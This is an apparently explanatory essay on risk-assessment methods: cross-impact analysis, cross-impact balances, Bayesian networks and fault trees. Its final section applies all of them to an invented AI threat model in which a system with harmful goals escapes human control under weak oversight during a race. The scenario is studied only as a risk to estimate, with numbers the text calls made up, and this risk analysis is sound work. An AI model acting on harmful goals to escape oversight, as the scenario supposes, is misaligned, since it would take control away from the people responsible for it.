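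Two fair coin tosses can produce both extremes. Let A be heads on the first toss and B heads on the second. If C happens exactly when the tosses differ, all three events can never occur together. If C happens exactly when the tosses match, all three occur together a quarter of the time. The probabilities for any two of the events are the same under both rules, so they can't show which rule applies.

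If the catastrophe requires all three conditions, its probability could be anything from zero to 25%, and more careful estimates for the pairs would not narrow the range. Gordon's program would report about 12.5%, because all the odds ratios are 1 and it treats the events as independent. That figure depends on how the program combines influences, since the experts have said nothing about what happens when two events have already occurred. Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events, but says that asking about them would add enormously to the work.

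The gap between the numbers a cross-impact matrix supplies and those a full joint distribution needs widens quickly as events are added. Ten events require 90 matrix entries, which Gordon already considers tedious. If the entries are coherent conditional probabilities, half of them follow from the other half, as Edward Jackson and William Lawton noted in 1976. That leaves 45 separate judgements plus the ten initial probabilities, whereas the joint distribution has 1,023 free numbers.

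### Attempts at repair

Norman Dalkey raised this problem in 1972. According to Schindler, Dalkey argued that analysts comparing the likelihoods of whole scenarios would have to ask about higher-order interactions or find a more logical assumption to use instead.

Murray Turoff, in the same year, gave up the requirement that the estimates obey the usual rules of probability. In Turoff and Bañuls (2011), in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, this position rests partly on an analogy with quantum mechanics. Turoff's method converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds, a scale on which 0.5 becomes zero and influences can simply be added:

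ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)) = Gᵢ + Σⱼ CᵢⱼPⱼ.

Here Cᵢⱼ is the influence of event j on event i, and Gᵢ stands for all the events the analyst left out. In an example about software projects, Turoff alone supplied about 196 estimates for 18 events, and the paper concludes that omitted events account for only 9% of the total influence.

That conclusion seems too strong. Gᵢ is whatever number makes the equation balance at the initial probabilities. If the listed influences happen to add up to the right total, Gᵢ is zero even when the analyst left out the most important cause.

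Turoff also replaced the random draws with a fixed procedure. The program picks the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 1, assumes the likelier outcome, updates the probabilities of the other events and repeats until it has settled every event. Schindler sees little reason to assume that the most probable event will happen first, or at all, especially in an unexpected crisis. This is a serious fault for rare disasters, because the procedure would tend to rule out early on an event with a 5% chance, and it produces only one scenario.

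Duperrin and Godet introduced the SMIC-74 method in *Prospective des systèmes*. It allows for contradictions in experts' estimates and looks for the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Experts estimate the chance of each event overall, its chance if each other event happens, and its chance if that other event does not. A computer then searches for the joint distribution closest to these estimates, measured by the sum of squared differences. For events 1 and 2 in Gordon's matrix, taken alone, this would put the chance of both happening halfway between 0.125 and 0.24. If the experts were really answering a question about causes or time order, the compromise would be coherent but would answer neither that question nor the one they were asked.

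The three-event proof also applies to SMIC-74. Schindler cites Mitchell and Tydeman's finding that very many sets of scenario probabilities can fit the estimates equally well. The ranking of scenarios then depends on which set the computer happens to find.

In *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) treat the experts' statements as constraints on the joint distribution and calculate the lowest and highest overall risk that the constraints allow. They illustrate this with a nuclear waste repository. In the three-event example, their method would give a range of 0 to 25% rather than 12.5%, because the matrix does not support a more precise answer.

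### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart dropped the probabilities in 2001. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, notes that critics had objected to basing complex quantitative calculations on expert judgements. In his method, cross-impact balances, experts only score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. Variables can have any number of states, as in a morphological field. Researchers still use the method for large problems. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes how they apply it to a model of interacting global crises.

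To test a scenario, the analyst looks at one variable at a time and adds up the scores that the rest of the scenario gives to each of its states. If z is the scenario and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score that the chosen state of variable i gives to state l of variable j, the impact sum is

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l).

A scenario is consistent if each variable's chosen state has an impact sum at least as high as any of its other states, so the combined impacts don't favor changing any variable's state.

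Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds +3 to the score for his agreeing. Max also influences Tom, and Max's disagreement adds −2 to the same score. If Helen agrees and Max disagrees, Tom's impact sums are +1 for agreeing, 0 for indifference and −1 for disagreeing. Agreeing has the highest sum, so any scenario with this combination in which Tom is indifferent is inconsistent. The five people have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of opinion, and only two are consistent. Everybody is indifferent in one, and in the other Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other, because Helen and Max influence them both.

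With a small table, the analyst can check every combination. Alternatively, the analyst can use succession, which starts from any scenario, moves the inconsistent variables to their highest-scoring states and repeats. In one example with the five acquaintances, Tom starts out indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. The sequence reaches the second consistent scenario after five rounds and stays there, since a consistent scenario is a fixed point. Other systems end up in a cycle.

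The chemistry example becomes a simple cycle if declining returns promote the use of computers (+2) and stable returns hinder it (−2), while computers hinder declining returns (−2) and the absence of computers promotes them (+2). Each score has the opposite sign for the opposite outcome. Starting from declining returns and no computers, companies adopt computers. Returns then stabilise, so companies lose interest in computers, and returns decline again. None of the four combinations is consistent, and the system passes through all of them in turn.

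The main advantage of cross-impact balances over Gordon's program is that they can handle such feedback loops. Gordon's program settles each event once per play, so an effect can never change its cause. Many AI threat models contain these loops. For instance, a race may weaken oversight, and weak oversight may let the race speed up. Cross-impact balances can show whether a loop settles into a stable state and which other conditions would have to change to break it.

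The steps of a succession are not a forecast of the order of events, however. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for choosing the next step:

- move every inconsistent variable to its best state at once;
- move every inconsistent variable, but only to a neighbouring state;
- move only the variable under the greatest pressure;
- move the first inconsistent variable in a list that runs from fast-changing to slow-changing.

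All four have the same consistent scenarios, but they can produce different cycles and can lead the same starting point to different ends.

A consistent scenario's weight is the number of starting scenarios that lead to it. This is not a reliable measure of probability because, like the number of surviving combinations in a morphological field, it depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, picks the scenario with the greatest weight in each period, joins them into a chain and calls this the most probable path. Zhao acknowledges that the weights depend on the succession rule, and that with a fully symmetrical table, extremely good and extremely bad scenarios would have equal weight, so the chain might jump from one to the other between periods.

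The loss of probabilities is a bigger problem for risk assessment than for ordinary planning. If the scores favour strong oversight over weak oversight by a single point under certain conditions, the method rejects as inconsistent every scenario that combines those conditions with weak oversight, even though weak oversight might actually follow a third of the time. Salo and colleagues point out that risk assessors usually want conservative estimates, which may be higher than the true risk but not lower. A method that keeps only the best-supported states can easily underestimate the risk, because a catastrophe may well begin with a development that the scores weigh against.

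### Adding shocks

Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, tries to recover some of these lost scenarios. The model follows a system through several periods and applies two kinds of shock. Structural shocks randomly change the scores in the matrix, as if the influences had shifted. Dynamic shocks change the impact sums during succession but not the matrix, and part of each shock carries over into the next period.

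Ross also measures how far a scenario is from consistency. For each variable, the margin is the impact sum of the chosen state minus the highest impact sum among the other states, and the scenario's margin is the lowest of these. In the five-person example, the starting scenario has a margin of −2, because Nancy's disagreement scores −1 and her agreement would score +1. The sum of the negative margins over all periods measures how inconsistent a path was along the way, even if it ended in a stable state.

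The example models a country's path to lower carbon emissions, using 15 variables with three states each, or about 14 million combinations. Panels of experts simulated by AI provided the scores. Ross ran the model 500 times in each of several set-ups: with one unusually strong shock in 2030, with three different matrices representing different kinds of world, with ordinary random shocks, and with an uncertain matrix. For the uncertain matrix, the program drew every score afresh from a range around the panels' best estimate, and the range widened with each period.

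High emissions were at or near zero in nearly all the runs with a fixed basic matrix. With the uncertain matrix, 14 of 500 runs (2.8%) ended in high emissions. An analyst using only the best estimates would probably have missed that outcome. This exercise is useful for a threat model because it shows which disasters depend on the experts being slightly wrong about how conditions affect each other.

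Ross says the method does not supply scenario probabilities, so the 2.8% is not the probability of high emissions. The figure depends on how much random variation Ross allowed, and many of those settings were conventional or illustrative. The runs with an uncertain matrix also included both kinds of shock, so we cannot attribute the result to the uncertain scores alone. Every run used the same 15 variables, so changing the scores at random can reveal an overlooked combination of those variables but not a cause outside that set.

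## Bayesian networks: one probability model from many causal links

A Bayesian network determines how likely a whole scenario is, which a cross-impact matrix does not do because its entries cover only pairs of events. The network consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each variable that gives the probability of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states. Analysts have built such networks for oil markets, intelligence questions and AI risks.

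### One table for each variable

Pearl, the computer scientist who gave the method its present form, uses an example with five variables in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014). The season affects whether it rains and whether somebody turns on a sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery.

- Season → Rain → Wet → Slippery
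- Season → Sprinkler → Wet

The following numbers are made up, with two seasons instead of Pearl's four.

| Season | Chance of this season | Chance of rain | Chance that the sprinkler is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rainy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The pavement is wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and dry otherwise. A wet pavement is slippery 80% of the time and a dry one never is.

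The probability of a complete scenario is the chance of the first variable's state, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. In general, each factor may depend on all the earlier variables. In a Bayesian network it depends only on the variable's direct causes, or parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ),

where ∏ means that we multiply the factors for all the variables. For the pavement this is

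P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet).

The chance of a dry season with rain, no sprinkler and a wet, slippery pavement is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.04. The five tables require 11 numbers, while specifying the joint distribution directly requires 31. The difference grows with the size of the model. For ten two-state variables, each with at most two parents, the tables require at most 35 numbers instead of 1,023.

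Any probabilities in the tables give a valid joint distribution, provided that each row adds up to 1. Experts therefore can't contradict themselves as they can in a cross-impact matrix, although they can still be wrong. The number missing from the example with two coin tosses and three events was the probability of C when A and B have both happened. If C has arrows from A and B, its table must include this probability, which is 0 if C requires the tosses to differ and 1 if C requires them to match.

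The model needs fewer probabilities because some arrows are missing. By drawing no arrow from the season to slipperiness, the modeller claims that the season affects slipperiness only through whether the pavement is wet. Once we know whether the pavement is wet, also knowing the season doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery. The diagram would be wrong if fallen leaves made dry pavements slippery in autumn.

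An arrow commits the modeller to much less than a missing arrow does, since the numbers in the table may show no effect. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) points out that if we put the variables in any order and draw arrows from each to all the later ones, the diagram fits every possible distribution. A critic should therefore look first at the arrows the modeller left out. With enough data, statisticians can test these omissions, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) surveys the methods.

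### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three connected variables without a direct link between the outer two can form three patterns.

In a chain, such as rain → wet → slippery, the outer variables are usually correlated, but learning the middle one removes the correlation. The same happens with a common cause. Rain and the sprinkler are correlated because both depend on the season, but within a single season they are independent.

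A common effect works the other way round. Rain and the sprinkler are independent within a season, but they become dependent once we know that the pavement is wet. Suppose that it is the dry season. Rain has a probability of 0.2 and the sprinkler 0.5, which gives four cases:

| | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No rain | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The pavement is wet in three of them, with a total probability of 0.6. The sprinkler is on in 0.5 of that 0.6, so seeing wet pavement raises the sprinkler's probability from 50% to 83%. If we then learn that it rained, only the top row remains, and the sprinkler's probability falls back to 50%. This is called explaining away, because the rain explains the wet pavement without the sprinkler. In a similar example in *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, learning that it rained lowers the sprinkler's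 probability from 43% to 19%. Learning that the pavement is slippery has the same effect as seeing that it is wet, because slipperiness is evidence of water.

Explaining away can mislead people who study only accidents. Someone who looked only at wet pavements in the dry season would find that the sprinkler had been on every time it had not rained and half the time it had rained. They might conclude that rain stops people from watering, when in this example rain and watering are unrelated within a season. Collections of accident reports have the same problem because they leave out the days when nothing went wrong.

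### Seeing and doing

So far, the arrows need only show which variables depend on which. Reading them as causes takes a further judgement, because the probabilities don't show which way an arrow should point, as with the race and weak oversight. *Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pearl, 2019) uses the example of smoke and fire. An arrow from smoke to fire fits the data as well as one from fire to smoke, but clearing the smoke does not stop the fire.

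The causal reading lets us calculate the effect of an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(x). Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the operation as replacing the mechanism that normally sets a variable with a constant and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In the diagram, we delete all the arrows into that variable. In the product formula, we delete its factor. After somebody turns the sprinkler on regardless of the season, the joint probability of the other variables is

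P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet).

In the numerical example, seeing the sprinkler on suggests that the season is dry and lowers the chance of rain from 40% to 27%. If we turn the sprinkler on ourselves, we learn nothing about the season, so the chance of rain stays at 40%.

We can often calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary observations, without an experiment. The rule is to take the result separately for each state of the variable's parents and average over how common those states are. For the chance of a slippery pavement if we turn the sprinkler off, this gives

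0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.32.

On days when the sprinkler happens to be off, the figure is 0.37, because those days fall more often in the rainy season. An analyst without records of the season could average over rain instead and still get 0.32. Pearl gives a general criterion for choosing which variables to average over.

### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers drew related diagrams before Bayesian networks existed. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and traces it back to combinations of failures joined by AND and OR. An event tree starts with an initial failure and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard works. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both, according to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues.

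*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) shows how to turn any fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each basic component becomes a variable without parents, and each AND or OR gate becomes a variable whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. A fault tree is therefore a Bayesian network with independent first causes and no uncertainty about how failures combine.

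The example is an industrial controller with three parallel channels. It fails if two channels, both power supplies or the device that compares the channels fail. The chance of failure within 400,000 hours is 22%, whichever method the engineer uses. The network also makes it easy to reason backwards from a failure. Before the controller fails, a channel's input unit has a 10.6% chance of being faulty and its output unit has a 9.3% chance. Once the controller has failed, those chances rise to 17.2% and 20.4%. The output unit is then more likely to be faulty because the input side has more backup. A technician would need the second pair of figures to decide which part to check first.

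The fault tree's assumption that components fail independently is often its weakest point. Each power supply has a 12.6% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 1.6%. Adding a 5% chance of a flood that disables both would roughly quadruple that, to about 6.5%. Shachter and Bertrand (2013), in *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams*, consider the standard fault tree too restrictive for most problems for this reason. Engineers can work around the assumption, as *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) does by splitting the calculation according to whether each shared component has failed, but every two-state shared cause can double the number of cases. In a Bayesian network, a shared cause is one more variable with arrows to whatever it affects.

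Bayesian networks can also represent combinations of causes that don't always produce their effect. Portinale and Bobbio imagine a spare power supply that is available 30% of the time when the other two have failed. The probability of losing power when those two fail then drops from 1 to 0.7.

An event tree is also a special case of a Bayesian network. The probability of each ending is the product of the probabilities along its branches. This is the product formula with the variables in time order, where each variable can depend on all the earlier ones. If a branch makes a later safeguard irrelevant, that safeguard's variable needs an extra "not applicable" state. If the analyst gives the sprinklers the same chance of working whether or not the fire alarm worked, the network has no arrow from the alarm to the sprinklers.

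Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, prefer Bayesian networks partly because fault trees have a static structure that is hard to update. This is a fair point about new evidence, since a network can recalculate every probability after an observation. But the arrows in an ordinary network are as static as the branches of a fault tree, and somebody has to redraw them when the world changes.

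### Filling in the tables

A two-state variable with k two-state causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the causes' states. Few experts could give 1,024 sensible answers about a variable with ten causes, so modellers usually calculate most of these probabilities from a few judgements.

The most common shortcut is noisy-OR. The expert gives, for each cause, the probability pᵢ that it would produce the effect by itself. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so

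P(effect) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ),

where the product covers the causes that are present. This takes k numbers, plus an optional one for causes outside the model.

| Causes | Full table | Noisy-OR with a background term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, tried this on a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees, built with a plant pathologist. One variable was growth late in the season, which makes trees vulnerable to cold. The pathologist put its chance at 0.1 with none of the listed causes present, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone and 0.8 after late pruning alone. Because the last two figures already include the background chance p₀ = 0.1, the formula has to avoid counting it twice:

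P(growth | both) = 1 − 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × (0.2/0.9) = 0.91.

The pathologist had said 0.9 when asked directly. For another variable, an extended noisy-OR replaced 18 judgements with five, and its results differed from the direct answers by at most 0.15.

Noisy-OR assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself and that its chance of doing so doesn't depend on which other causes are present. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) calls the first assumption natural for diseases, which are sufficient causes of their symptoms more or less by definition, and treats the second as a good approximation. Both are much less plausible for a threat model in which the danger comes from a combination of conditions. If two conditions each carry a 2% risk of disaster alone but a 50% risk together, noisy-OR would put the combined risk at about 4%.

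It can also get the direction of an inference wrong. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (2013) proves that two-state noisy-OR variables always produce explaining away once we observe the effect. Suppose a vault opens with two keys together or, occasionally, with a drill. If we find the vault open and learn that a thief stole one key, we should think it more likely that the other key was stolen too, but a noisy-OR model would treat it as less likely.

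Ranked nodes are a shortcut for variables whose states have a natural order, such as very low to very high. The modeller places the states of every variable on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect's probabilities follow a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale and centred on a weighted average of the causes. The expert supplies a weight for each cause and one figure for the spread. For a five-level variable with three five-level causes, these four numbers replace a probability table with 125 rows.

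The method assumes that the steps on each scale are comparable and that the causes combine as an average. For example, averaging plenty of fuel with no spark would predict a medium-sized fire, when there would be no fire at all. Modellers can use a weighted minimum instead, which handles such cases better, but they have to recognise when it is needed. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes a related method that averages whole rows of the table. The expert fills in at most 15 of the 125 rows and gives the weights, and a formula calculates the rest.

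Some entries need more care than others. Henrion shows that an error in the probability of a cause can't grow when we reason forwards to its effects, but it can grow when we reason back from conflicting evidence. In the apple model, weather records made cold stress in the region 95% likely, but suppose that nobody had reported any. If the chance of no reports during real cold stress is 2.5%, the probability of cold stress drops to 33%. If that chance is 10%, the probability drops only to 67%. Two experts who both called a lack of reports "very unlikely" could therefore disagree about whether cold stress was more likely than not.

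### Loops and time steps

A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, because the product formula would no longer give a probability distribution. Suppose A and B each have a 90% chance if the other occurs and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Multiplying the two tables gives 0.81 for both events, 0.81 for neither and 0.01 for each event alone. These add up to 1.64, but probabilities must add up to 1.

Modellers can still represent feedback by making a copy of each variable for each time step. In the chemistry example, declining returns on laboratory research led companies to adopt computers, which improved returns. With yearly copies, returns in one year affect the use of computers in the next, which affects returns in the year after that. The arrows always point forwards in time, so they never form a loop.

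Making a copy of each variable for every year requires more numbers. If two variables each depend on both of their values in the previous year, each needs four numbers a year. Over ten years that comes to 74, including two for the starting year. If the tables stay the same from year to year, ten are enough, but this assumes that the influences never change in strength, which is hard to believe of a technology that looks quite different every year. The length of the step also matters, because yearly copies can't show two variables driving each other up within a month.

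### Hard cases for the causal reading

Suppose that half of all factory owners care about safety. Of these, 90% employ a safety officer and 90% avoid serious accidents. Among the other owners, both figures are 10%, and the officers have no effect on accidents. An analyst who has records only of officers and accidents will find that 82% of factories with an officer avoid serious accidents, compared with 18% of those without one. If the analyst draws an arrow from officers to accidents, the network will predict that making officers compulsory raises the share of factories avoiding serious accidents to 82%, when it will actually stay at 50%.

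No amount of additional data on the same two variables would reveal the mistake. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if the data and the assumptions in the diagram are enough to determine it. We can test this for any diagram with the rules of his do-calculus. Here, the effect isn't identifiable once we allow for a hidden common cause.

A hidden cause can sometimes be detected. Henrion's pathologist first thought that cold stress in an orchard and reports of cold stress in the region were linked only through winter weather records. On reflection, the two seemed more closely related, and the discussion revealed a missing variable, actual cold stress in the region. This was possible because the diagram had no arrow between the two, and that omission could be questioned. The factory diagram has only two variables and an arrow between them, so it implies no independence that anyone could test.

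Even without hidden causes, several diagrams may fit the same data. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that two diagrams can represent the same distributions exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. Three of the possible diagrams for a, b and c pass this test together:

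| Diagram | What changes if we set b from outside |
|---|---|
| a → b → c | c only |
| a ← b ← c | a only |
| a ← b → c | Both a and c |

In all three diagrams, a and c are independent once we know b. The paper calls such diagrams experimentally indistinguishable, which is true only of passive observation. Setting b and watching a and c would tell them apart. Data can rule out the fourth diagram, a → b ← c, in which a and c are independent until we learn b. The problem is worst when a cautious modeller draws an arrow between every pair of variables. Five variables then have 120 equivalent diagrams, one for each order of the variables.

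Scientists usually determine the direction of a causal arrow from experiments and timing. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bayesian networks aren't necessarily causal* argues that causal models are useful mainly because one network can describe many instances, including days when somebody has switched the sprinkler off or put up a tarpaulin. A catastrophe model has no comparable instances of the catastrophe itself, so its makers have to decide the direction of the final arrows from what they know about the people and machines involved.

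Adversaries cause a different problem, because they may react to the intervention. Suppose burglars in a town try the front door 80% of the time and the back door 20% of the time, and always get in. A network with no arrow from locks to the burglar's choice of door would predict that an unbreakable lock on the front door prevents 80% of burglaries. If burglars notice the lock and use the back door instead, it prevents none. The modeller can add the missing arrow, but then has to supply the probability that a burglar who sees the lock will try the back door. Records from before anyone had such a lock don't contain that probability.

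Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders may also keep responding to each other, both within a single attack and from month to month. Adding time steps to the model can represent this, but requires estimating many more numbers. Keeping a static model and revising it often takes less work, but the owner of the house would then learn what the lock achieves only after buying it.

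## One AI story taken through all three methods

The story of the racing AI companies is small enough to work through by hand with all three methods. Its five variables are the race (R), weak oversight (O), harmful goals (M), a warning incident (W) and lost control (C). All the numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, so the results illustrate how the methods work but are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

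Suppose an analyst believes the following about the ten years from 2027 through 2036:

- A race has a 50% chance.
- Oversight has a 60% chance of being weak if there is a race and a 20% chance if there isn't.
- The system has a 20% chance of having harmful goals.
- A warning incident has a 50% chance if the goals are harmful and a 10% chance if they aren't.
- People can lose control only if the goals are harmful. The chance then depends on oversight and on whether there was an incident:

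| Chance of lost control, given harmful goals | No warning incident | Warning incident |
|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight | 30% | 10% |
| Strong oversight | 5% | 1% |

### The morphological field

The analyst finds that only one of the 40 pairs of states, lost control without harmful goals, cannot coexist. Eight of the 32 combinations contain that pair, which leaves 24. People lose control in eight of those and keep it in the other 16.

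That single exclusion is a strong claim. It removes the ending in which people lose control through an accident, and another analyst using the same method could have kept that ending.

Strong oversight and lost control can occur together, even though strong oversight includes the authority to stop the system. The variable describes oversight at release, and an overseer may later fail to act or lose the power to act. Making this pair a second exclusion would leave 20 combinations. On the analyst's own numbers, strong oversight is in place in 18% of the cases in which people lose control, so the exclusion would omit nearly a fifth of the risk.

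A third of the surviving combinations end in lost control, while the analyst's beliefs imply a probability of about 2%.

### The cross-impact matrix

For a cross-impact matrix, the analyst needs five initial probabilities and 20 pairwise judgements. Someone who held the beliefs above and made no arithmetical mistakes would give these answers, read as conditional probabilities:

| If this event occurs | R | O | M | W | C |
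|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Initial probability) | 50% | 40% | 20% | 18% | 1.96% |
| R: race | – | 60% | 20% | 18% | 2.64% |
| O: weak oversight | 75% | – | 20% | 18% | 4.00% |
| M: harmful goals | 50% | 40% | – | 50% | 9.80% |
| W: warning incident | 50% | 40% | 56% | – | 2.56% |
| C: lost control | 67% | 82% | 100% | 23% | – |

The 4% chance of lost control under weak oversight is an average. With weak oversight, the chance is zero if the system's goals are harmless and 20% if they are harmful. The 20% is midway between 30% and 10% because an incident is as likely as not. Harmful goals have a 20% chance, so the average is 0.2 × 20% = 4%. An expert who thought that weak oversight carried a 4% risk whatever the system's goals would give the same number.

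In this matrix, a careful reader could still recover the condition from the 100% in the bottom row, which means that nobody ever loses control without harmful goals. This works only because the entry is exactly 100%. Suppose the analyst allows for accidents, with a small chance of lost control even when the goals are harmless. Two different sets of beliefs then produce the same matrix:

| Chance of lost control | First set of beliefs | Second set of beliefs |
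|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals, weak oversight, no incident | 30% | 24% |
| Harmful goals, weak oversight, incident | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful goals, strong oversight, no incident | 5% | 9% |
| Harmful goals, strong oversight, incident | 1% | 1% |
| No harmful goals, weak oversight | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| No harmful goals, strong oversight | 0.5% | 0% |

Both sets of beliefs give the same 20 matrix entries and the same five initial probabilities. Under the first set, weak oversight matters only when the goals are harmful. Under the second, it also matters when they are harmless, because accidents happen only under weak oversight. A regulator deciding whether to inspect systems that seem harmless would need to know which set is right, but pairwise judgements can't capture the difference.

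### The Bayesian network

The analyst draws five arrows:

- R → O
- M → W
- M → C, O → C and W → C

The tables need 14 numbers, compared with 31 for the joint distribution. Eight of the 14 are for lost control, which has three direct causes. Four of those eight are zero because the goals are harmless in those cases.

To find the probability of lost control, start with oversight. The chance that it is weak is

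P(O) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

If the goals are harmful, the chance of lost control is 0.20 under weak oversight and 0.03 under strong oversight, averaging over whether there is an incident. The diagram has no arrow connecting goals and oversight and no common cause of the two, so they are independent, and

P(C) = 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.03) = 0.0196, or 1.96%.

The original story, with a race, weak oversight, harmful goals and lost control, has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.20 = 1.2%. It accounts for about three fifths of the risk.

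If somebody prevents the race, the chance of weak oversight falls to 0.2 and the risk becomes

0.2 × (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 0.0128, or 1.28%.

The risk falls by only about a third because the race affects control solely through oversight, which may be weak anyway. Guaranteeing strong oversight even during a race would lower the risk to 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.6%. On these numbers, this would cut the risk by twice as much as preventing the race, although the model doesn't show which would be easier.

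For the race, observing and intervening give the same answer, because nothing in the diagram causes it. For a warning incident they point in opposite directions:

| Warning incident | Chance of lost control |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether there will be one | 1.96% |
| We observe one | 2.56% |
| Somebody causes one | 0.92% |
| We observe that there was none | 1.83% |
| Somebody prevents any from happening | 3.00% |

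With harmful goals and an incident, the chance of lost control is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 4.6%, whether the incident happened by itself or somebody caused it. The difference lies in how likely the harmful goals are. Incidents happen mostly to systems with harmful goals, so seeing one raises the probability of such goals from 20% to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56%.

The risk after an observed incident is therefore 56% of 4.6%, or 2.56%. Suppose instead that a regulator provokes the system into doing limited damage in public, and could have done so whatever the system's goals were. The incident is then no evidence about those goals, so their probability stays at 20% and the risk is 20% of 4.6%, or 0.92%. In the diagram, the intervention deletes the arrow from M to W and keeps the one from W to C.

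This calculation assumes that a provoked incident would frighten people as much as a spontaneous one. If people dismissed it as a stunt, the benefit would disappear.

Loss of control is more common after incidents (2.56%) than without them (1.83%). An official who prevented incidents for that reason would raise the risk from 1.96% to 3%. The cross-impact matrix contains only the 2.56%, and someone who read that entry as a causal effect would make the same mistake.

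### Adding a loop

So far a warning incident has lowered the risk directly. Now suppose that the incident also strengthens oversight and that strong oversight slows the race. Since the race weakens oversight, the two now affect each other.

In cross-impact balances, the analyst replaces the probabilities with scores. The table shows made-up scores for the named state of each variable, and the opposite state gets the same score with the opposite sign.

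| If this holds | Race | Weak oversight | Incident | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | – | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| No race | – | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak oversight | +2 | – | 0 | +1 |
| Strong oversight | −2 | – | 0 | −2 |
| Harmful goals | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| No harmful goals | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Incident | 0 | −3 | – | 0 |
| No incident | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the last column, lost control is favoured only when weak oversight and harmful goals occur together. Their scores then add up to +2, while either condition alone gives 1 − 2 = −1. Weimer-Jehle constructs a logical AND from pairwise scores in the same way, and proves that such scores can reproduce any rule about a finite set of states, using extra variables if necessary. The scores can therefore represent a joint condition that the matrix of conditional probabilities could not.

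The drawback is that cross-impact scores can't express a 20% chance. With the scores used here, weak oversight and harmful goals always lead to lost control. If the analyst had instead scored the more likely outcome higher in every case, people would always have kept control, because the chance of losing it is never above 30%, and the results would have contained no catastrophe.

Five of the 32 scenarios are consistent, meaning that no variable's total score favours its other state:

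| Race | Oversight | Goals | Incident | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | Harmful | No | Lost |
| Yes | Weak | Harmless | No | Kept |
| No | Strong | Harmful | No | Kept |
| No | Strong | Harmless | No | Kept |
| No | Strong | Harmful | Yes | Kept |

Without an incident, the loop can settle into either a race with weak oversight or no race with strong oversight. With an incident, it can settle only into the second, because the incident's −3 outweighs the race's +2. Strong oversight then ends the race, and the absence of a race keeps oversight strong, and vice versa, even if people forget the incident. This result depends on a one-point difference. If the analyst had scored the incident −2, the combination of a race, weak oversight, an incident and lost control would also have been consistent.

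The outcome also depends on the order of changes. Suppose there is a race, strong oversight and no incident. If oversight changes first, it becomes weak and the race continues. If the race changes first, it ends and oversight stays strong. If both change at once, the race ends just as oversight weakens, and in the next round both change back, so the system cycles forever. The scores alone don't show which of these would happen. Ross describes this kind of model as structured expert judgement stepped through time and warns against treating it as dynamics validated against data.

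A Bayesian network handles the loop by copying the variables for each time step. Here the original tables describe a system released in 2027, and the copy describes a second system released in 2032. The chance of a race before the second release is 60% if oversight of the first system was weak and 40% if it was strong. Oversight of the second system depends on that race as before, except that an incident with the first system halves the chance of weak oversight. The analyst needs four new numbers and can reuse the rest.

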